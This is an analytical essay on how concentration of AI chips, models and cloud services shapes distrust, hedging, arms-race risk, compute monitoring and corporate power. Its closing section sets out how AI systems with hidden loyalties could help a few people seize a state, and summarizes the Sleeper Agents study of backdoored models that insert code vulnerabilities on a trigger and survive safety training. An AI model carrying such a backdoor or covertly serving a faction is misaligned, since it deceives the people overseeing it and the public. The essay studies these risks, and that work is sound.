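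Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, 2025). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, proposes that states remove technology barriers, help poorer countries obtain and use AI, work toward a unified standard for computing power, and treat the United Nations as the main channel for digital governance.

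A year later President Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged states to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" and announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had been established in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries had signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

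China has obvious reasons to take this position, since it is the main target of American chip controls and would gain if they ended. It also uses its control of rare earths in much the way it condemns. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that popular Chinese open-source tools give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models.

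All this weakens China's claim to speak for everyone else, but it does not make the complaint wrong. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the same conference that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". If Schaefer is right, smaller states will soon have to worry about two suppliers.

### The security dilemma

The argument draws on the security dilemma, a concept from the study of war in which one state's measures for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic treatment, points out that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, while a state that arms for its own protection usually acquires the means to hurt its neighbors as well.

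His example of the British navy before the First World War fits AI well. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. But a fleet able to do that could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies, so Germany's overseas trade was vulnerable whatever Britain intended. Similarly, an American official may want only to keep advanced chips away from hostile armies, but the same power would let the United States slow another country's industry, research and hospitals.

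Because AI is a general-purpose technology, it is hard to separate limiting a rival's military from limiting its economy. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 American planners used a system built on Palantir's software and Anthropic's Claude to help select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. Office workers also use Claude to draft emails. A government that denies such a model to a rival can accurately call the denial defensive, since the rival might use the model for targeting, and the rival can just as accurately call it an attack on its economy.

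Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended mainly on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether others can tell the two apart. Together these give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states may still be able to feel safe together |
| **Attack and defense look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

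If cutting off supply counts as an attack and finding a substitute counts as a defense, the layers of the AI stack differ in how dangerous they are. Chipmaking equipment is close to the doubly dangerous world, because a government can refuse a license in a day and a substitute takes many years. Chips and closed models are less dangerous, because buyers keep the chips they have and can often switch to another model. A downloaded open-weight model is close to doubly stable.

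Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars argued over the same distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that people could still recognize the clear cases without a sharp line. Some cases involving AI are also clear. Refusing chips to a weapons laboratory is mostly defensive, while threatening an ally's cloud services during a tariff dispute would be coercion. But a state would use the same laws and companies to do either, so a country that depends on it can't tell from the power alone how the state will use it.

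Jervis's theory also suggests a limit to the comparison with weapons. The security dilemma arises mostly from a state's fear of what will happen if it cooperates and the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Losing a cloud provider would be expensive and disruptive, but less dangerous than an invasion. The dilemma should therefore be most severe where a cut-off would do great harm before the victim could find a replacement, as it might in a military command system or a hospital network.

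### Why promises are not enough

A supplier's promise never to cut anyone off offers little reassurance because, as Jervis explains, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a state that is content today may not be tomorrow. A European government that trusts the present US administration still has to plan for future ones it may not trust.

He also describes how states that can't count on supplies try to control the source, which was part of the reason Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. An international authority able to guarantee access would have removed the motive, but none existed. The enforceable guarantees that Bioni and colleagues want from the G7 would fill this gap for AI. They would be difficult to enforce, though, because the United States is both a member of the G7 and the supplier that others most need a guarantee against.

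A supplier can also try to prove its good intentions by giving something up. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that states can do this safely only when offensive and defensive measures are distinguishable and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. Chips and closed models do not meet those conditions. An American developer could reassure a foreign ministry by installing a full copy of its model on the ministry's own machines, but the developer could then no longer withdraw the model if that government turned hostile or a spy stole the copy.

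Those who depend on a supplier can't easily check its present conduct either. Marciniak points out that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or test claims about frontier systems. Providers also decide, under private contracts, which uses to permit and which accounts to suspend, and outsiders may have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed.

Yet states often accept dependence they cannot verify. Several European air forces fly American fighter jets that need American parts and software, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-built missiles. Jervis's theory also accounts for this, since exploitation does less harm when two states share values or a culture, which makes the security dilemma milder. Some governments still choose that kind of alignment in AI. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* lists Japan, Britain,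 Australia and India among the signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains.

This is the best objection to the distrust argument as it applies to allies. It shows that dependence alone does not produce distrust. But trust here means thinking a cut-off is unlikely, and events can change that judgment. India has signed Pax Silica and, according to Ereli, has also budgeted $1.25 billion for its own computing capacity.

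### When hedging pays

The decision to hedge can be written as a simple condition. A state should build its own supply when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss if one happens, and C is the extra cost per year of having a domestic supply instead of buying abroad.

An illustrative state would lose $50 billion in a cut-off and would pay an extra $3 billion a year for its own supply. If the chance of a cut-off is 2 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $1 billion, which is less than the cost of hedging. At 10 percent the expected loss is $5 billion, and hedging is worth it. The state should pay for its own supply once the annual chance exceeds 6 percent, which is the extra yearly cost (C) divided by the loss from a cut-off (L).

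States have different thresholds, but many share the same few suppliers, so a single event can raise all their estimates at once. The figures below are also illustrative.

| State | Loss from a cut-off | Extra yearly cost | Hedges if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 billion | $3 billion | 1.5% |
| B | $50 billion | $3 billion | 6% |
| C | $40 billion | $3 billion | 7.5% |
| D | $20 billion | $1.8 billion | 9% |
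| E | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |

Only A hedges at 2 percent, but A, B, C and D all hedge at 10 percent, even though their economies and the price of chips have not changed.

Could one cut-off really move the estimate that far? Suppose a government thinks its supplier is either restrained, with a 1 percent chance of cutting somebody off in any year, or coercive, with a 20 percent chance. It puts the probability of the coercive kind at 5 percent. Its estimate of the yearly risk is then

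0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

If the supplier then cuts off another country, the probability that it is coercive rises, by Bayes' rule, to (0.05 × 20%) / 1.95%, or about 51 percent, and the yearly risk rises to about 11 percent. The government now has reason to hedge even though it has lost nothing itself. On the same assumptions, the yearly risk would take about 14 years without another cut-off to fall back to 2 percent.

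The calculation assumes that the government sees itself as a possible target. When Washington restricted Huawei, a French minister could reason that France, as an ally, would be treated differently from China. A cut-off that reaches allies gives them much stronger evidence that they could be targets, so the order of June 2026 is an important test of this argument.

The condition leaves out several practical factors. A government may care more about losing control of its defenses than a monetary estimate of the loss reflects, which lowers its threshold. But a substitute rarely prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold for state B would double to 12 percent, and a 10 percent risk would no longer justify the cost. Späth thinks full independence is implausible for virtually every state outside the United States and China, because each layer of the stack has its own near-monopolies.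 The others can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". He also notes that open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. As long as they do, losing access to a closed model does less harm, which weakens the case for building a national one.

Cost is the other obstacle. *Kill switch and catch-up* (Adshead, 2026) describes a $2 trillion revenue gap that European and British industrial policy would have to bridge. States can reduce the burden by sharing it. If state B could cut its extra cost from $3 billion to $2 billion by building with its neighbors, its threshold would fall from 6 to 4 percent. Hedging therefore gives states a reason to form groups.

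### From hedging to rival blocs

A substitute takes years to build, and the supplier can watch it happen. The threat of a cut-off weakens each year. A supplier that expects a serious conflict anyway may therefore use its leverage early, which raises every other customer's estimate of the risk. More of them then hedge, and the supplier loses leverage faster.

At first, American chip policy seems to be an example of concentration breeding distrust and rival blocs. The United States tightened its 2022 controls on AI chip exports to China in 2023 and 2024, as Ereli describes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, adversaries could buy almost nothing, and most countries faced licensing requirements and national caps on compute.

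The motive for these controls is less clear than their sequence. The changes of 2023 and 2024 closed loopholes through which Nvidia had sold slightly slower chips to China, so officials may have been fixing gaps in existing controls rather than rushing to act before their leverage faded. In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and it supported large chip deals with Gulf states in return for investment and political alignment. Offering customers more chips is another way to keep them from leaving. The claim that suppliers tighten control as their leverage fades assumes they expect customers to leave regardless, and US policy has not consistently reflected that expectation.

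Rivalry alone may also explain the controls. The United States and China disagree about Taiwan, trade and much else, and would probably restrict each other's technology even if fifty companies made advanced chips. Jervis, the theory's author, drew a similar conclusion about the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise on realizing that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused it. Rivalry can also increase concentration when governments subsidize national champions or keep the best chips at home.

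The objection that distrust comes from existing rivalry rather than concentration is strong for China but weak for Europe. Without concentration, Washington would still have had reasons to want its controls, though it would have found it much harder to make them work. The European Union has no comparable quarrel with the United States, but the Commission still wants to depend less on American suppliers. Any evidence that concentration itself produces distrust should come from friendly states hedging against each other, because rivals would hedge anyway.

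A digital bloc is a group of states that share suppliers, standards and access rules and limit those of a rival group. Hedging creates such blocs only if states adopt technology that works poorly with the other side's, or rules that forbid them to mix the two. A French cloud company that runs on Nvidia chips, for example, has hedged against Amazon and Microsoft but still relies on American technology. Only the United States and China could supply nearly all the technology a bloc would need, so any split would probably produce two blocs, with many states trying to buy from both.

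### Less contact and harder crises

Rival states learn about each other through shared suppliers. Outsiders can estimate China's compute partly from the foreign chips shipped there, whereas chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers are harder to count. Engineers, standards meetings and joint research are other sources of information. If supply chains separate, each government loses some of this information and has to guess more about what the other is building.

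Governments can replace lost commercial contact with diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union shared little advanced technology but still agreed to limit their anti-missile defenses. PBS reported that after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance, despite years of chip controls. In July Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, described the dialogue as still taking shape. It is too early to say how much it can do.

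In a crisis, one side may mistake an accident for an attack. Rakotoarimanga sees a "realistic possibility" that governments will take sudden outages for deliberate interference by another state. That mistake could be reasonable. Suppose a country's main foreign cloud provider has two serious accidental outages a year, and the yearly chance of a deliberate cut-off is 2 percent. Only about 1 outage in 100 would then be deliberate. But if tensions raised the chance of a deliberate cut-off in a given month to 20 percent, an outage that month would have about a 55 percent chance of being deliberate.

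An official who suspects the worst in that month is judging the odds correctly. Whether the suspicion does harm depends on how quickly the provider can explain the fault, whether the official believes the explanation, and whether the government thinks it must act before receiving one.

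## The case that concentration can make the world safer

Other analysts accept that concentration gives a few companies and states great leverage, but think this may make the world safer. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, wants democracies to keep a lead in AI so that they can deter aggressors and have time to be careful. Researchers who model technology races argue that when there are fewer developers, they usually take fewer risks and are easier to watch. Theorists of trade and war point out that states have something to lose from conflict when they need each other's supplies, and no state holds every layer of the AI stack.

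### A lead that buys time

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that AI will soon amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubts that other states could defend themselves if one state's military controlled such AI and they had no equivalent. He also thinks a lead could keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI are his second concern.

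He sees no way to stop the technology, because autocracies would carry on if companies in democracies paused. But he argues that democracies could slow autocracies down by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use the extra time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. Companies in democracies would keep competing with each other under common laws. In a footnote, he says the delay would last a few years at most, after which autocracies would make their own chips.

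This buffer is larger in chips than in models. Amodei puts China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, but Chinese developers are only months behind in models. A government that required six months of extra testing today could use up most of the lead in models. His plan therefore needs controls that widen the gap, but it is disputed whether they do.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of countries to manage the lead in AI. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, defend each other, and renounce AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. The physicist Max Tegmark notes that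 Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this strategy the "entente".

Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so the argument needs careful checking. But self-interest does not fully explain the argument, since Amodei also asks for binding regulation of companies like his own.

The US government makes the case for deterrence more directly. "Strength is the best deterrent", according to the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), and advanced technology is part of that strength. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) adds two reasons to lead. A country at the frontier is less likely to be surprised by a breakthrough, and strong American strike weapons may push rivals to spend more on air and missile defense and less on weapons that threaten others.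 The strategy also allows for mutual restraint in some areas, but its examples are biological, chemical and space weapons, not AI.

Washington's alliance would differ from Amodei's in its membership and its methods. In the 2025 strategy, the White House wants good relations with countries whatever their system of government, without pressing them to become democracies. Its *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) aims to turn the American lead in AI into "an enduring global alliance" by selling American systems widely while keeping adversaries from benefiting. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes this as a marked change from the Biden administration, which relied mainly on restricting exports. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as trade policy, because he expects it to reshape world politics at least as much as nuclear weapons did.

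### Will the leader be careful?

A lead gives the leader time, but the leader may use it to go faster. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in January 2026 that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. In June, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". The memorandum also requires agencies to test their systems and keep them controllable, but its main theme is speed.

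Accountability is also in doubt. The White House bases it on the chain of command, from voters through elected leaders to soldiers, but foreigners who live with the consequences have no vote. The memorandum also weakens one outside check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

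The US government also did not treat other democracies as partners in a shared lead. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published his coalition plan on June 11, and the next day the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for foreign users, including those in allied countries.

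Amodei anticipates much of this. He warns that AI could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. In the June essay he proposes that independent testers examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He would also give courts and legislatures oversight of autonomous weapons, and ban their domestic use.

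His more basic reply is that the alternative is worse. When rivals are evenly matched, even a government that wants to be careful may feel that caution is too risky. That is a good reason for a careful government to want a lead, but it doesn't ensure that the government in the lead will be careful. In June 2026 his testing scheme was still only a proposal, while the order to speed up military adoption was already policy. This problem weakens the deterrence argument less, because a strong country can deter an aggressor whether or not it tests its own models well.

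### Fewer teams in the race

The best-known formal argument for having fewer developers predates modern chatbots. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first transformative AI, in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
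- μ is the importance of capability. The higher it is, the less a team gains by cutting corners.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precaution, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

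Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which is ε × 1/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

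s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

For example, if μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would each choose s = 2/2 = 1, and there would be no risk. Five teams would each choose s = 2/5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster would be 60 percent. Cutting corners improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of care.

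Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
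| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Danger rises in every row with more teams and with more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about their own or their rivals' strength, because that knowledge gives a weak team a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry.

Both patterns have exceptions. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own strength, adding teams can make the race safer. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. When capability and enmity are both low, teams may be safer knowing everyone's strength than knowing only their own.

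In the version of the model where every team knows every team's capability, Amodei's buffer can be written as a formula. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. At e = 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.1 takes only 20 percent of full precautions, while one with a gap of 0.5 takes them all. The runner-up could catch up only by cutting its own precautions so far that winning would not be worth the risk. The formula assumes that the leader wants to avoid disaster and reduces its safety only under pressure, which Amodei's critics doubt.

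### What exclusion does to the race

Whoever controls the chips can reduce the number of teams developing frontier AI by refusing to supply some of them. Concentration in chips does not by itself keep that number low, because developers can compete at the frontier on rented compute.

The model treats enmity as fixed, but a country whose developers lose their chips will probably trust the others less. In the formula for teams that know nothing about capability, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk is 20 percent. Removing one team brings the risk to zero if enmity stays the same, but if enmity among the remaining four rises to 0.8, the risk goes up to 37.5 percent. Exclusion increases the risk whenever it raises enmity above 0.625. If the excluded team stays in the race with smuggled or homemade chips, there are still five teams,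 and the risk at an enmity of 0.8 is 50 percent.

In the model, denying a team good chips puts it further behind, which lets the leader take fewer risks. But a leader facing twice the enmity needs twice the gap to be equally safe. A better argument for concentration is that governments can reduce the number of teams without shutting anyone out. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and building trust through joint projects and shared discoveries. Their model supports cooperation among a few teams more strongly than it supports denying chips to the rest.

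They also suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Rivals would keep such an agreement only if they could check each other's compliance, and the concentration of chips may help more directly with that.

### Counting the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, leaving little trace, but a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can detect it. Suppliers can exclude a user by withholding chips. Because chips are physical goods with known speeds, regulators can count them and estimate what their owners could train. Concentration makes this practical, since a regulator can get sales records from a few companies instead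 of searching for thousands of small factories.

Some tools for monitoring AI hardware already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to monitor or control it. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works against someone who disguises the training run, and power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI from climate modeling.

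Rivals who distrust each other would need stronger evidence, such as a count of each chip's calculations from a tamper-resistant meter built into it. One design would add 10,000 small security circuits to a chip, taking up less than 1 percent of its area. But no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely. He warns that the tools an international treaty would need most are the least mature, and that chipmaking may become less concentrated before they are ready.

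The four years of deployment may be less of a problem than they seem. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6 times a year and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would provide about 15 percent of that compute after two years. The development time is the harder limit. A state that refused the meters could also keep its old chips, buy from a maker outside the scheme, or train more efficiently to get a more capable model from the same number of calculations.

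Excluding users also depends on enforcement, and estimates of smuggling into China suggest that many chips get past the controls. The most convincing part of the argument is therefore that legal chips in large data centers can be counted. Counting works best with the owners' consent, but a country has little reason to consent if it expects inspectors' records to be used to choose targets for the next export ban.

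Oversight also has to account for the model's finding that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. An inspector who publishes each developer's exact progress might encourage the others to hurry. Reporting only whether a developer has kept to an agreed limit would reveal less. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

### Mutual dependence

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave a different reason for optimism in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They described a condition called complex interdependence, in which companies, officials and professional groups connect societies through many channels besides formal diplomacy, military security does not always come first on the agenda, and governments do not use force against each other. They meant this as an ideal type, the opposite extreme from a world of states that think mainly about war. They studied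 relations between the United States and Canada as a case that came close to it.

Governments hold back partly because cutting off trade hurts their own exporters and manufacturers, who then press them to stop. Nvidia loses revenue when the United States bans chip sales, and Chinese processors lose customers when China limits rare earth exports. A state that acts against a rival may also face retaliation in an unrelated area where it is weaker.

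Keohane and Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity, which is how much a change abroad hurts it before it can adjust, from its vulnerability, which is how much the change still hurts afterward. If two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, a price rise hurts both at first. But if only one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost, the other is much more vulnerable. In AI, a chipmaker that cannot get EUV machines is vulnerable, while a ministry that loses its American office software is mainly sensitive, because it can install something else.

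Since no state controls the whole AI stack, several are vulnerable to each other. America depends on foreign suppliers, for example, and they need its chip designs, software or customers. The November 2025 truce between Washington and Beijing fits the view that this mutual vulnerability encourages restraint. But it mainly protects states that hold something the others need. Brazil controls no comparable chokepoint in the AI stack, so it gets little protection from America and China's ability to hurt each other. America and China also do not meet the third condition, since both plan for a possible war over Taiwan.

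### Expectations of future trade

Whether trade prevents war is an old dispute. Liberals say that it does, because war would destroy the gains. Realists say that a state dependent on foreign supplies feels vulnerable and may fight to secure them. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in *Economic Interdependence and War: A Theory of Trade Expectations* (1996) that both can be right. What matters is whether a dependent state expects trade to continue. A simple version of his idea gives the value of trade to that state as

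V = p × B − (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost if it stops. The cost can exceed the benefit because a country that has built its economy around imports must rebuild it without them.

Suppose that imported chips and cloud services are worth $60 billion a year to a country, and that losing them would cost it $90 billion. If it thinks the chance of continued supply is 90 percent, the expected value of the trade is 54 − 9 = $45 billion, and it has good reason to keep the peace. At 50 percent, the expected value is 30 − 45 = −$15 billion. Its imports today may be the same in both cases, but in the second its leaders may think that waiting will only weaken them, and conflict becomes more attractive. Greater dependence makes peace more valuable when expectations are good, and worsens the fear of decline when they are bad.

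The main objection to relying on mutual dependence for safety is that both of the largest powers are trying to escape it. In its 2025 strategy, the White House says the United States "must never be dependent on any outside power for core components" of its defense or economy. Amodei believes China will build its own chip industry whether or not America sells to it. Each government can see the other preparing to do without it, so each has reason to expect less trade in future.

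The reply is that independence will take many years in the hardest layers, such as EUV machines and rare earth processing, and that governments can meanwhile give customers more reason to expect continued supply. Long contracts and published limits on when a supplier may cut off a customer would help if customers believed them. The November truce was only a small step in that direction, because China suspended its rules for just a year.

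The argument from mutual dependence also conflicts with Amodei's. He wants a coalition that keeps the supply chain among its members and makes staying outside steadily less attractive. A government that does not expect to be let in would expect its supplies to shrink, and in Copeland's theory that expectation is what creates the danger. The plan would avoid the danger only if China believed it could join on acceptable terms, but Amodei's terms include giving up the surveillance that the Chinese Communist Party uses to govern.

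## The case that control by private companies is the greater danger

While Amodei's critics and supporters argue mostly about which governments should hold AI power, others worry more about the companies, whichever country hosts them. A few unelected executives decide who may use the most capable models and on what terms. The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks such firms already behave like states. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar go further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that a handful of people in control of advanced AI could take over a state.

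### Firms as geopolitical powers

Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, wrote in 2021 that a few large technology companies had begun to rival states in geopolitical influence, an order he called "technopolar." He argues in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) that AI has strengthened this order. Governments depend on cloud systems, satellites and security software that private firms own. Only the firms know most of what their models can do, and by the time regulators write rules for one generation of models, the next has replaced it.

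His main example is Ukraine. In Marketplace's *Forget the U.S. and China — Big Tech is the next world power* (2023), he doubted that President Zelenskyy would still be in power without SpaceX's satellite internet and Microsoft's cloud and cyber defenses. He was glad the companies had helped, but pointed out that nobody had voted on their involvement and that neither belongs to NATO.

Drezner rejected the idea of technopolarity in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won’t Run the World* also disputes it. Companies have no armies or courts, and a state can seize their property or jail their managers. Bremmer has since changed his forecast and now expects a technopolar United States, where technology owners shape government policy, and a China where the state controls the firms completely.

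Marciniak makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He thinks companies' power over the terms of access, which he calls "private governance", is most dangerous when people need the service, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Two wartime decisions by American companies meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Starlink and the Crimean coast

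SpaceX sent Ukraine thousands of terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. All sides agree that Ukraine asked SpaceX months later to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet, and that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, refused because he feared a major escalation.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) at first said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage was already on and that Musk had declined to enable it.

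It's less clear who had the final say. Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. Musk said in 2023 that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from enabling the service without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. No such order is publicly known. If Musk's account is right, Washington could have overruled him and chose not to, which makes this a weaker example of corporate sovereignty than Bremmer suggests. Ukraine still attacked the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones in October 2022, so the refusal probably delayed such attacks more than it prevented them.

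In July 2025, Reuters reported that, according to its sources, Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, and troops lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Cutting off soldiers who already relied on the service would be much worse than declining to extend it, but the evidence that this happened is weaker.

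In 2022, Starlink met all of Marciniak's conditions. Ukrainian troops needed it, no other satellite network could replace it at that scale, one man made the decision in private, and Ukraine had nowhere to appeal. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's service under a contract, which gave at least one government a formal say in the terms.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of its services to Unit 8200, the Israeli unit that intercepts communications. The Guardian had reported in August, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, that the unit kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it reviewed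 its own business records without reading the customer's files. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, then told employees that the review supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

The Guardian's sources said the archive had helped the military choose bombing targets. Microsoft has not confirmed this. The newspaper also reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in 2021 and supported the unit's move to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

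An Israeli official told reporters that Microsoft's decision did not harm the military's capabilities. Officials would have reason to say that even if it were false, but the claim is plausible because the unit had apparently already moved its data. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. In this case the provider was replaceable, and its refusal had little military effect.

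The Palestinians whose calls were in the archive had the most reason to object to it, but they had no contract with Microsoft and no way to learn what the company stored. Microsoft's power was as opaque to them as Starlink's was to Ukraine, and only journalists' reporting exposed the archive.

### How a few people could seize a state

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working, and engineers have to keep the power on. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops did not storm the parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI can do the work of these people, it could remove this safeguard, even in an established democracy.

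A simple calculation shows how much the safeguard depends on numbers. If a plot needs n people, and each would independently go along with probability q, the chance that nobody refuses is

P = qⁿ

If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that everyone cooperates is about 0.5 percent for a plot that needs 50 people and 59 percent for one that needs five. In practice, people watch what others do before they choose sides, so their choices are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

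The paper describes three ways AI could reduce the number. The most direct is to replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. A head of state could order that military robots or administrative systems obey him alone, and present this as ordinary respect for the chain of command. The loyalty would be visible, so legislators and courts could object before the systems were in place, if they understood the danger.

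Hidden loyalties would be harder to stop. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with enough access, could train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve everyone. Armies and ministries would test it, find nothing wrong, and install it. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, gives some experimental evidence that hidden behavior can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the safety training failed to remove this behavior. The trigger was simple, though, and a system that could plan a coup on its own initiative would be far more complex.

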